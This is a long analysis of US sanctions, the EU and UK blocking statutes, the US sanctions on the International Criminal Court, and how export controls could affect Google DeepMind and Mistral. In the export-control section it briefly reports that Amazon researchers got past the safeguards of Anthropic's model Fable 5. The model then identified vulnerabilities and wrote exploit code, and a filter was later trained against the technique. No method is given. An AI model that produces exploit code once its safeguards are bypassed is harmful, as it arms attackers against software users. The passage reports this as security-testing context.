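Companies that want to avoid both the EU fine and the risk of US sanctions can leave Iran without giving a reason. The Commission's guidance lets them drop Iranian business on commercial grounds, and it is hard to prove that they left because they feared sanctions.

The EU's Court of Justice considered Article 5 of the EU blocking statute in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank. In November 2018, days after the United States blocked the bank, Telekom cancelled the contracts. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States. The bank argued that Telekom had broken Article 5.

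The judges ruled on three points that would matter to any company in the bank's position:

1. Article 5 applies even if no American official or court has ordered the company to do anything. Telekom could break it by anticipating what Washington wanted.
2. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence in court suggests at first sight that it was complying with listed sanctions, the company must prove that it had another motive.
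3. A court may annul the cancellation, provided that the effect on the company is not disproportionate. The court must weigh the company's likely losses, and may take into account that it never asked the Commission for permission to comply.

The second point helps the customer considerably, because the supplier holds the evidence about its own motives. The third partly offsets that advantage. The more a supplier has to lose in the United States, the better its argument that keeping the contract would be disproportionate, so the statute is weakest against the largest suppliers. A blocked lab might be able to force a small Bavarian hosting company to keep serving it, but not a telecoms group.

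### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the statute when it left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020. The UK version covers US measures on Cuba and Iran, and ministers take the decisions the Commission used to take. Breaking Article 5 is a crime punishable by a fine.

English judges have been sympathetic to companies that fear US sanctions. In *Lamesa v Cynergy Bank* (2020), a British bank had stopped paying interest on a £30 million loan from a company owned by Viktor Vekselberg, a Russian businessman whom the United States had blocked. The loan was in sterling and neither party was American. The Court of Appeal still let the bank withhold the interest, because paying could have exposed it to secondary sanctions and the contract excused non-payment needed to comply with mandatory law. The blocking statute did not apply, since the Russia sanctions were not on its list. If the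 United States blocked a London lab whose contracts had a similar clause, the lab's British customers might be able to stop paying it lawfully.

### The sanctions on judges and prosecutors

The Iran measures threatened companies that dealt with a sanctioned target, whereas the ICC sanctions directly targeted Europeans and people working in Europe. The White House issued the executive order *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025) in February 2025 under the emergency powers act, IEEPA. It followed the court's 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. By the autumn of 2026 the United States had imposed blocking sanctions on nine of the court's 18 judges and four other officials, according to *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026).

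These were blocking sanctions on individuals, not secondary sanctions. But the order also contains a secondary threat, because it lets the government block foreigners who supply goods or services to anyone already blocked.

Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge at the court, told Le Monde in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He could no longer use Visa, Mastercard or American Express cards, and some European banks had also closed judges' accounts. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge also under sanctions, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant had stopped responding to her.

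Primary sanctions left the American companies little choice. The European banks could have kept open euro accounts with no US link, so they closed them either out of over-compliance or in response to the order's threat of secondary sanctions, though the effect on the judge was the same either way.

### Microsoft and the court's search for other suppliers

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson added that Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

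The two versions are compatible. One mailbox stopped working while the court's other accounts stayed active. It remains unclear who made the decision, and whether the court agreed to it freely or to keep the rest of its service.

Court officials have talked more about their general dependence on American companies. One said that these companies directly or indirectly supported over 90 per cent of the court's work at the start of 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), an interview with the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Open-source software suits a customer in this position because the customer can keep running it after a supplier leaves, though it still needs servers and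 somebody to do the maintenance.

Buying from European companies did not solve the problem. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that ProcoliX, a small Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email with no American parent, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court in September 2026. At that point the United States had only threatened to sanction the court as an institution, so ProcoliX had nothing to comply with yet. Customers who choose Mistral or another European lab for its independence from American technology have reason to ask about this risk too.

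A survey gives some evidence of how widespread the caution is. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that two news organisations, Investico and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, surveyed 100 non-profit organisations and found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court. Not every withdrawal was over-compliance, because the survey included American groups such as Human Rights Watch, which US law binds directly. Non-profits also differ from technology companies, which usually have more American business to lose and less attachment to the court.

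### The court itself

On 9 October 2026 the United States blocked the whole court. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) announced four general licences on the same day, which allow some business to continue:

- Activities needed to keep the court running may go on for 180 days, until 7 April 2027.
- Telecommunications and enterprise software have their own licence.
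- Another licence covers pension payments.
- The fourth covers certain transactions for the court's detainees.

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying a Dutch newspaper, reports in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) that the software licence has no end date. If so, American technology companies may keep selling to the court after most other American suppliers have to stop. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve US economic and security interests. Washington can use such exemptions to avoid pushing a customer towards foreign software, and it would have the same reason to exempt American cloud companies if it ever blocked a foreign AI lab.

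Sexton warns against taking much comfort from the licences. The United States can withdraw them at any time, and companies are probably cutting ties already. Payments look like the hardest problem. The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called finding a way to keep them going "challenging".

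The judges can also go to court in the United States, where three of them are suing to overturn both their own sanctions and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A win would help the court more than anything Brussels can offer, because it would remove the American prohibition itself.

### What the EU has done since

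As of 4 December 2026, the EU had not extended its blocking statute to the US sanctions on the ICC. The justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, gave no clear answer when asked that day whether it would, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He pointed to diplomacy and to a recent notice about EU companies continuing to serve the court.

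The EU had not used its blocking statute against the US sanctions on the court, despite requests to do so. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies called for the statute in October (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026). The court's registrar, who runs its administration, complained that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels was leaving companies uncertain (Faggionato, *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*, 2026). But in November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described the statute as a last resort (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute*, 2026).

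The Commission can add the American order to the statute's annex by itself, without a new law, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. It consulted the public in 2021 about strengthening the statute but has not done so.

The EU has a second tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which became law in 2023. It lets the EU retaliate with tariffs or limits on services, investment and public contracts when another country uses trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. Governments must first agree, by a qualified majority, that coercion is taking place. The EU did not use it in the 2025 tariff dispute or in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland.

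The ICC sanctions might qualify. The State Department said the 180-day licence would give the court's member countries time to show progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). This puts pressure on governments, including most of those in the EU. It is less clear that a ban on providing services to a court counts as a trade or investment measure. A ban on providing services to a French AI company would fit the definition much better.

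### Would protection work if Europe tried harder?

Sexton thinks most EU companies would rather pay an EU fine than risk losing access to the American financial system, and the Iran episode supports him. The EU's blocking statute covered the Iran sanctions from August 2018, but the large companies left Iran anyway. Chinese banks, which had no blocking statute to consider, later gave up Russian business for much the same reason. China has since adopted its own counter-sanctions laws, which may carry more weight with companies that depend on the Chinese market.

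Duval accepts that the statute disappointed over Iran but argues that the ICC is an easier case. A bank that traded with Iran had a lot to lose in the United States, but a company that supplies the court with meals or electricity may have nothing to lose there. Even a modest EU fine could then outweigh the American threat, and the statute would give the company a good excuse to offer Washington. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, also wants the Commission to act before the licence expires.

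There has been too little enforcement for either side to prove much from it. Al-Haq notes that authorities have rarely applied the statute and that member states have taken different approaches. One of the few serious attempts succeeded. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers because an American investor was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the statute, and the threat of a fine gave the bank and its buyer a reason to ask Washington for an exception. BAWAG obtained American permission to keep the customers and reopened their accounts.

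The EU has also won an exception for a large company. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived sanctions on Total over an earlier investment in the same South Pars gas field. The EU had adopted the blocking statute and begun a case at the World Trade Organization, and both sides wanted to avoid a trade war. In 2018 France, Germany and the United Kingdom asked for exemptions for their companies, and the Trump administration refused. The statute was in force both times, so the outcomes differed mainly because the two administrations cared to different degrees about a dispute with Europe.

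Duval's argument seems right for the court's caterers but doubtful for its bank, and most of an AI lab's suppliers are more like the bank. If the United States blocked a lab in Paris and the Commission promptly listed the order, the statute might keep the lab's landlord, electricity company and some smaller French customers doing business with it. The statute would have much less influence over a bank with dollar accounts, and none over a chip designer in California. Sexton suggests that the Netherlands should guarantee protection to companies that keep serving the court. A French government that wanted to save a blocked lab would probably have to go further and provide the banking and computing power itself.

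## Google DeepMind: a London lab owned by an American company

Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm and develops Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. It began as DeepMind, a start-up founded in London in 2010, which Google bought in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a lab at its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

Secondary sanctions matter little to DeepMind because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a US person. If the US government objects to one of the lab's customers, it can forbid Alphabet from serving that customer and fine Alphabet for disobeying. The government does not need to threaten the London lab with the loss of its bank or suppliers.

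### The company behind the lab

The London company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings, which belongs to Google LLC and ultimately to Alphabet Inc., both American. DeepMind Technologies depends on the rest of the group for almost everything, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

| What a lab needs | Where DeepMind Technologies got it in 2024 |
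|---|---|
| Income | £1,325 million, all from research and development for other Alphabet companies |
| Staff | Other Alphabet companies employed them directly |
| Financial backing | Google LLC promised in writing to support the company for at least a year |
| Equipment | The company's own tangible assets were worth only £176,000 |

The computing must belong to other parts of Alphabet too. DeepMind Technologies reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating, an average of about 850 kilowatts. That is enough for offices, but a large cluster for training AI models draws tens of megawatts or more. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in data centres in many countries, though it does not generally disclose where it trains each model.

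About 1,200 DeepMind employees work in London, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), but the people who direct their work are increasingly in California. In August 2026 Google put its AI research and operations under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind leader who had moved to Mountain View that year. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He is staying in London.

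DeepMind Technologies has no outside revenue. Google builds Gemini into its own products, such as its search engine, and sells businesses access to it through Google Cloud. A hospital in Madrid that uses Gemini has a contract with a Google company and sends its requests to Google's servers. The main exception is Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

### Iran, Cuba and the ban on facilitation

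A foreign branch of an American company is a US person, but a foreign subsidiary usually isn't. Most US sanctions programmes therefore do not bind DeepMind Technologies directly. The Iran and Cuba programmes do. (A similar rule on North Korea covers only the subsidiaries of American financial institutions.)

The Cuba regulations apply to any company that US persons own or control, wherever it is organised. In 2019 OFAC imposed a penalty of about $5.5 million on AppliChem, a German chemicals maker that kept selling to Cuba after an American company bought it.

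Under the Iran rule, which dates from 2012, a foreign company owned or controlled by a US person may not knowingly do business with Iran's government, or with anyone under its jurisdiction, if the same deal would be illegal for a US person. A company counts as owned or controlled if the US person holds at least half of its shares, has a majority of the seats on its board, or otherwise controls its decisions. The American parent pays the penalty for violations. Berkshire Hathaway paid about $4.1 million in 2020 over sales to Iran by a Turkish subsidiary, even though the subsidiary's managers had hidden the sales from it.

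Under these rules, Alphabet would be liable even if DeepMind Technologies billed an Iranian customer in sterling, used only British staff and ran everything on a machine in London. Liability does not depend on dollar payments, as it did for CSE, or on American servers, as it did for SITA.

Obeying the American rules can be illegal in Britain. Suppose a Cuban hotel group offers to pay DeepMind Technologies for a model that forecasts bookings. The Cuba regulations forbid the deal unless OFAC licenses it, and the UK blocking law forbids the company to refuse because of those regulations. The company could ask OFAC for a licence or ask British ministers for permission to comply. It could also refuse for commercial reasons, which would be a credible explanation because it has no outside customers. The same explanation would be less credible from Google Cloud's British business, which does have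 them.

Walmart's Canadian subsidiary had this problem in 1997. It took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves, then put them back on sale after Canadian officials began investigating whether it had broken Canada's blocking law.

For targets outside Iran and Cuba, the main limit is the ban on facilitation. A US person may not approve, finance, guarantee or otherwise assist a foreign company's deal if the deal would be illegal for the US person. Some programmes include this ban expressly. In others, the ban on providing services for the benefit of a blocked party has much the same effect.

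The United States, for example, blocked the International Criminal Court in October 2026, but the United Kingdom does not sanction it. DeepMind Technologies could in principle agree to help the court search its evidence. But unless a licence covered the work, managers in California could not approve the contract, Google could not supply the model or the servers, and American employees in London would have to stay out of it. The London company has almost no resources of its own for the work. Its management also reports to Alphabet's board on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, so it would be hard to keep American decision-makers out of such a deal.

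### The order that switched off Anthropic's models

Sanctions limit whom DeepMind can serve. Export controls could stop its London researchers from using the lab's own models, as another company's experience in June 2026 showed.

On 9 June Anthropic, an American frontier lab, released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

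At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the same day that the order covered its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

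Anthropic and the US government disagree about whether the controls were necessary. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. A White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to the controls only as a last resort, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks.

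Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For the next few days, Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the version designed for the public, even though they could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards.

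On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, in more than 99 per cent of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had reported, and had promised the government earlier access to some future models. In the second letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

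### Is using a model remotely an export?

Commerce imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
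- A BIS regulation allows the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits badly with an order that covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

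The order also relied on a broad definition of an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an American chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats the company as having sent the design to India. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

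It is much less clear whether Anthropic releases its technology when a foreigner asks Fable a question and reads the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. The user never sees the model's source code or its weights (its trained parameters). BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It also said, in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought BIS lacked it.

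The government's best answer may be that a foreign lab can use remote access to copy some of what a model has learned, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. This reply seems good for ordinary customers, but it is less convincing for a lab that sends millions of carefully chosen questions.

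Under another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

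Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress had written to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether any other developer had received such an order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no review by other departments and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He added that AI developers were now aware that the bureau could restrict the spread of their models.

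The argument about remote access matters less for DeepMind than for Anthropic's customers, because a researcher who improves Gemini may need to work directly with its weights and source code. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the government's case would be strongest against the lab's own foreign staff.

BIS has no general licence requirement for model weights at present, but another private letter could impose one on a single company overnight.

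### The same order sent to Google

If Commerce sent Google a letter with the same wording about its newest Gemini model, the effect on each researcher would depend on their nationality, immigration status and location.

| Researcher | Likely position under the order |
|---|---|
| British citizen in London | Needs a licence, because sending the model's weights to London is an export |
| Indian citizen in London | Needs a licence, because releasing the technology to a citizen of a third country is a deemed re-export |
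| US citizen in London | Not barred by nationality, but Google still needs a licence to send the weights to London |
| British citizen in California on a work visa | Needs a licence, because access is a deemed export to the United Kingdom |
| British citizen in California with US permanent residence | Can carry on working |

Hassabis, who is British, would be among those excluded. DeepMind Technologies would be too, because the rules treat a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person. Moving a London researcher to Mountain View would not help until the researcher became a permanent resident, which can take years.

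Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers at American labs out of their own models. They note that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading labs were born abroad. Their argument overstates the effect in California, because many of those people have since become citizens or permanent residents. It may be close to true in London, where a British or French researcher has no particular reason to hold an American passport or green card.

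Google would find it easier than Anthropic did to separate Americans from foreigners among its staff, because it can check its own employment records. It could therefore cut off the London office within hours and let eligible employees in California continue. Gemini's development would slow down but might not stop, and much of the disruption would fall on the London office. Researchers there could still work on projects that did not use the new model, and on older models unless the order named those too.

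Google would find it harder to verify its customers' nationalities. Unless it could do so quickly, it would probably have to withdraw the new model from everyone, as Anthropic did, and offer an older one.

The lockout might be short. Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees back into Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Google would presumably ask for the same exemption on the first day. Losing the London staff for two weeks would be a minor disruption, but a lockout of several months would give Google a strong reason to move the most sensitive work to people whose access did not depend on a licence.

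Safety testing could create licensing problems even without an order. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing whether an unreleased model can help with weapons or cyberattacks could release controlled information to the tester. If a French researcher in London asks a model for a controlled design and gets it, the answer may need a licence even though the model does not.

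No order of this kind to Google has become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, since "is informed" letters are private. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

### What leaving Alphabet would change

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence through a separate legal structure within Alphabet, and that Google had ended the talks. Full separation from Alphabet would be a much bigger change than the one they sought.

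The Iran and Cuba rules would no longer apply to an independent DeepMind unless a new American owner controlled it. Managers in California would no longer have to approve its contracts, so facilitation would be a problem mainly for its American employees, investors and suppliers. It could work for the International Criminal Court using its own servers and take payment in euros.

Secondary sanctions would then matter. The lab would be a foreign company with its own bank accounts and customers, and the US government could threaten to block it for serving customers targeted by US sanctions. It would also have to replace more than £1.3 billion a year in income, all of which came from Alphabet. Many of the investors and customers most able to provide that much money are American.

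Export controls would change least if the lab changed owners, because technology subject to US export rules stays subject to them. The lab would still need a licence for any Gemini weights or code that Commerce chose to control. It could train a new model from scratch in Britain, which US rules would cover only if the model contained enough controlled American technology or fell under a foreign direct product rule. BIS could revive the abandoned rule of January 2025, which would have covered the weights of some models trained abroad on advanced chips. The lab would also still need advanced chips, whether rented from Google or bought from another American designer.

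Researchers can leave Google more easily than the lab can. David Silver, a prominent researcher in the London office, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. His company avoids the rules that come with an American parent, but it will face the same questions about chips, investors and customers as any other foreign lab.

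### Has any of this changed what DeepMind does?

There is no public evidence that US sanctions or export controls have moved DeepMind's research, hiring or customers.

The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives commercial reasons for the shift of power to California. Google was months late with its most powerful model and was losing researchers to rivals, and people familiar with the matter said that running the lab from two continents had complicated decisions. Export controls may also have made California more attractive, since Google announced the shift less than two months after the order to Anthropic. But some of the moves came before August, and nobody involved has publicly cited export controls as a reason.

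Key (2026), writing in the New Statesman just after the order, warned that American companies might find it less worthwhile to recruit in London. Google's spending since then suggests otherwise. Alessi (2026), in *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*, announced in November that Google planned to buy 6 Pancras Square. Business Quarter's *Google agrees purchase of King's Cross headquarters* (2026) describes the building as Google's longstanding British headquarters and links the purchase to the expansion of its AI research and commercial operations. The purchase is only modest evidence about DeepMind, because Google employs thousands of other people in Britain. Google's British arm cut almost 400 jobs in 2024, well before the order.

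DeepMind's London employees are in a dispute with management over military work rather than sanctions, and are due to vote on forming a union. Steinhorn reports that much of the campaign grew out of concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology, and that organisers want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds.

The British government is the customer with the most reason to worry. In December 2025 it made an agreement with DeepMind that gives British scientists priority access to some of the lab's AI tools, according to City AM. An order like the one to Anthropic in June could override that promise. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when that order took effect, businesses and government users in allied countries lost their access without any contractual remedy. The order increased European interest in suppliers such as Mistral,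 but no major customer is publicly known to have left Gemini because of it.

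## Mistral: a French lab with American investors and American chips

Mistral AI is a Paris company that trains large language models, many of them open-weight, and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023 after working for large American technology companies, and it now has about 1,000 employees. Unlike DeepMind, it has no American parent that the US government could give orders to, so the government would have to reach it through its investors, suppliers, banks and customers.

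### Who owns Mistral

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Samsung Electronics led the round. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names 23 investors, whose home countries are roughly as follows.

| Home | Investors in the September 2026 round |
|---|---|
| United States | PSG Equity (co-lead), Advent, BlackRock funds, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Headline, Hillspire, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures |
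| Europe | Scaleup Europe Fund (co-lead), ASML, Belfius, BNP Paribas, Bpifrance, Carmignac, Eurazeo, Korelya Capital, Phoenix Court, the state of Luxembourg |
| Elsewhere or mixed | Samsung Electronics (South Korea), DST Global (an international fund), Index Ventures (London and San Francisco) |

Microsoft also owns a stake but did not take part.

The number of American investors is a poor guide to who controls Mistral. The €3 billion round bought about 14 per cent of a company worth €21 billion, so even Samsung, which shared the round with 22 others, can have bought only a small minority. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, became the main shareholder in September 2025 when it paid €1.3 billion for 11 per cent, according to École Polytechnique (2025). The new shares would have diluted that stake to about 9.4 per cent, but ASML bought some of them, so its stake stayed above that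 level.

In May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry asked Mensch, who was under oath, whether Americans could buy the company. He replied that venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of it, and that he would gladly have taken European ones but there weren't any (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reported this as the figure for all foreign capital, but Mensch was referring only to venture capital firms. His figure probably left out Nvidia and Microsoft, which are not venture firms, and it predates the September round.

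The split of votes among Mistral's shareholders is not public. Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company, a French form whose articles can give some shares more votes than others. *Mistral AI*, an entry in the anonymous directory Europe Alternatives, says no single shareholder controls the company, which is plausible given the size of the known stakes.

American shareholders do not make Mistral a US person. The Iran and Cuba rules that bind DeepMind would apply to Mistral only if a US person owned or controlled it. An American takeover would therefore bring Mistral under those rules, and French politicians have worried about one. In *Préserver Mistral AI*, the deputy Chikirou asked the government in 2025 about reports that Apple was considering buying the company. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral turns such offers down. The French government could also block a takeover, because non-European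 buyers need its approval to take control of sensitive technology companies.

Sorting shareholders by nationality understates American influence, because some foreign shareholders also operate in the United States. Samsung makes chips in Texas, and ASML has factories in Connecticut and California, so neither is likely to defy OFAC for a minority investment.

### Debt, chips and data centres

Mistral borrowed about $830 million in 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, according to Rallies' *Mistral Raises $830M Debt for 13,800 Nvidia Chips*. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Mistral AI Raise?* lists the lenders as five French institutions, Japan's MUFG and Britain's HSBC. Both sources are weak, and the loan may have been made in euros, though it was reported in dollars.

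The currency of the debt matters little unless OFAC blocks Mistral. American banks would then have to freeze dollar repayments passing through New York. Euro repayments would avoid that, but the lenders might still want to end the relationship. BNP Paribas, a lender, shareholder and customer of Mistral, has particular reason to be careful because in 2014 it agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

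Mistral has reduced its dependence on American cloud companies by running its own computing clusters. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral has the largest cluster in France and trains its new models there. It also has a 25-megawatt site in Sweden and plans an 80-megawatt one in France for 2027. It buys and connects the servers, but relies on property developers for the buildings and cooling.

Mistral's chips are still American, and replacing them would be far harder than changing cloud provider, because Mistral would need both another supplier and software adapted to that supplier's hardware. Under the export rule of November 2026, Nvidia would also need a US licence to send Mistral chips if Nvidia knew that a Chinese company would rent them on a large scale.

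Mistral wants 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029 or 2030. Mensch put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion over five years. The whole September round would cover about 7 per cent of that, so Mistral needs lenders and large customers as well as shareholders.

One of those customers is Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres, and Microsoft will offer more of Mistral's models on its own platforms. The deal gives Mistral income to expand, but it also makes an American company one of its most important customers.

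### How many data centres abroad have American operators?

Mistral runs its own clusters, so it avoids a form of American control that is common elsewhere. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States to find out who operates them. The operator matters because its home government can order it to refuse a customer even after the chips are installed, when export controls on new ones would come too late.

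The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They checked every entry themselves. Their dataset covers existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, with information up to the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Because few projects disclose how many chips they have, the researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing power.

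| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The headline figure is very uncertain because 36 per cent of the value has no known operator. American companies' share is 48 per cent if they operate none of it and 84 per cent if they operate all of it. The sample may also lean towards American companies, which tend to announce large foreign investments with a dollar figure, and many Chinese projects are probably missing.

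Richardson and colleagues estimated that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's computing power. They took an outside estimate that 54 per cent is on American soil and added 48 per cent of the rest. The total is a rough guide to how much computing power Washington could try to assert authority over. A host government might resist, and an operator might be slow to comply.

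The finding about chips is firmer. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs. Mistral's data centres, most of which are too recent for the dataset, would count as having a local operator in France, but they also use American-designed chips.

### American customers and staff

About 75 per cent of Mistral's revenue came from Europe in May 2026, including 30 per cent from France, and the rest came from markets such as the United States and Asia. Its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Expansion will therefore increase Mistral's exposure to American sanctions unless European sales grow as fast.

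Staff at Mistral's office in Palo Alto, California, are US persons, as are any American citizens and green-card holders in its Paris office. Their number is not public, but they are probably a much smaller problem than the chips, since most of Mistral's research began in France and Britain with European staff.

Mistral also has smaller American dependencies that are easy to overlook. According to Mistral AI's *Legal Notice*, Vercel, a San Francisco company, hosts the website that carries Mistral's legal terms. Mistral could replace Vercel in days, but if it lost its American suppliers, it might have to make dozens of such replacements at once.

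### If Mistral served a sanctioned customer

Suppose an Asian oil refinery asks Mistral to build AI agents that plan its maintenance. OFAC has blocked the refinery for buying Iranian oil, but the EU has not sanctioned it. French law would allow Mistral to take the contract, and US primary sanctions would not forbid it if Mistral billed in euros, used its own French servers and kept US persons out of the work.

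Mistral's Palo Alto office and any American engineers would have to stay out of the deal from the first day, and Mistral could not run the service through Azure. Its other business, including its purchases from Nvidia, would continue as before unless the US government decided to punish the company for the deal. OFAC could then block Mistral for supporting the refinery, which would be a true secondary sanction.

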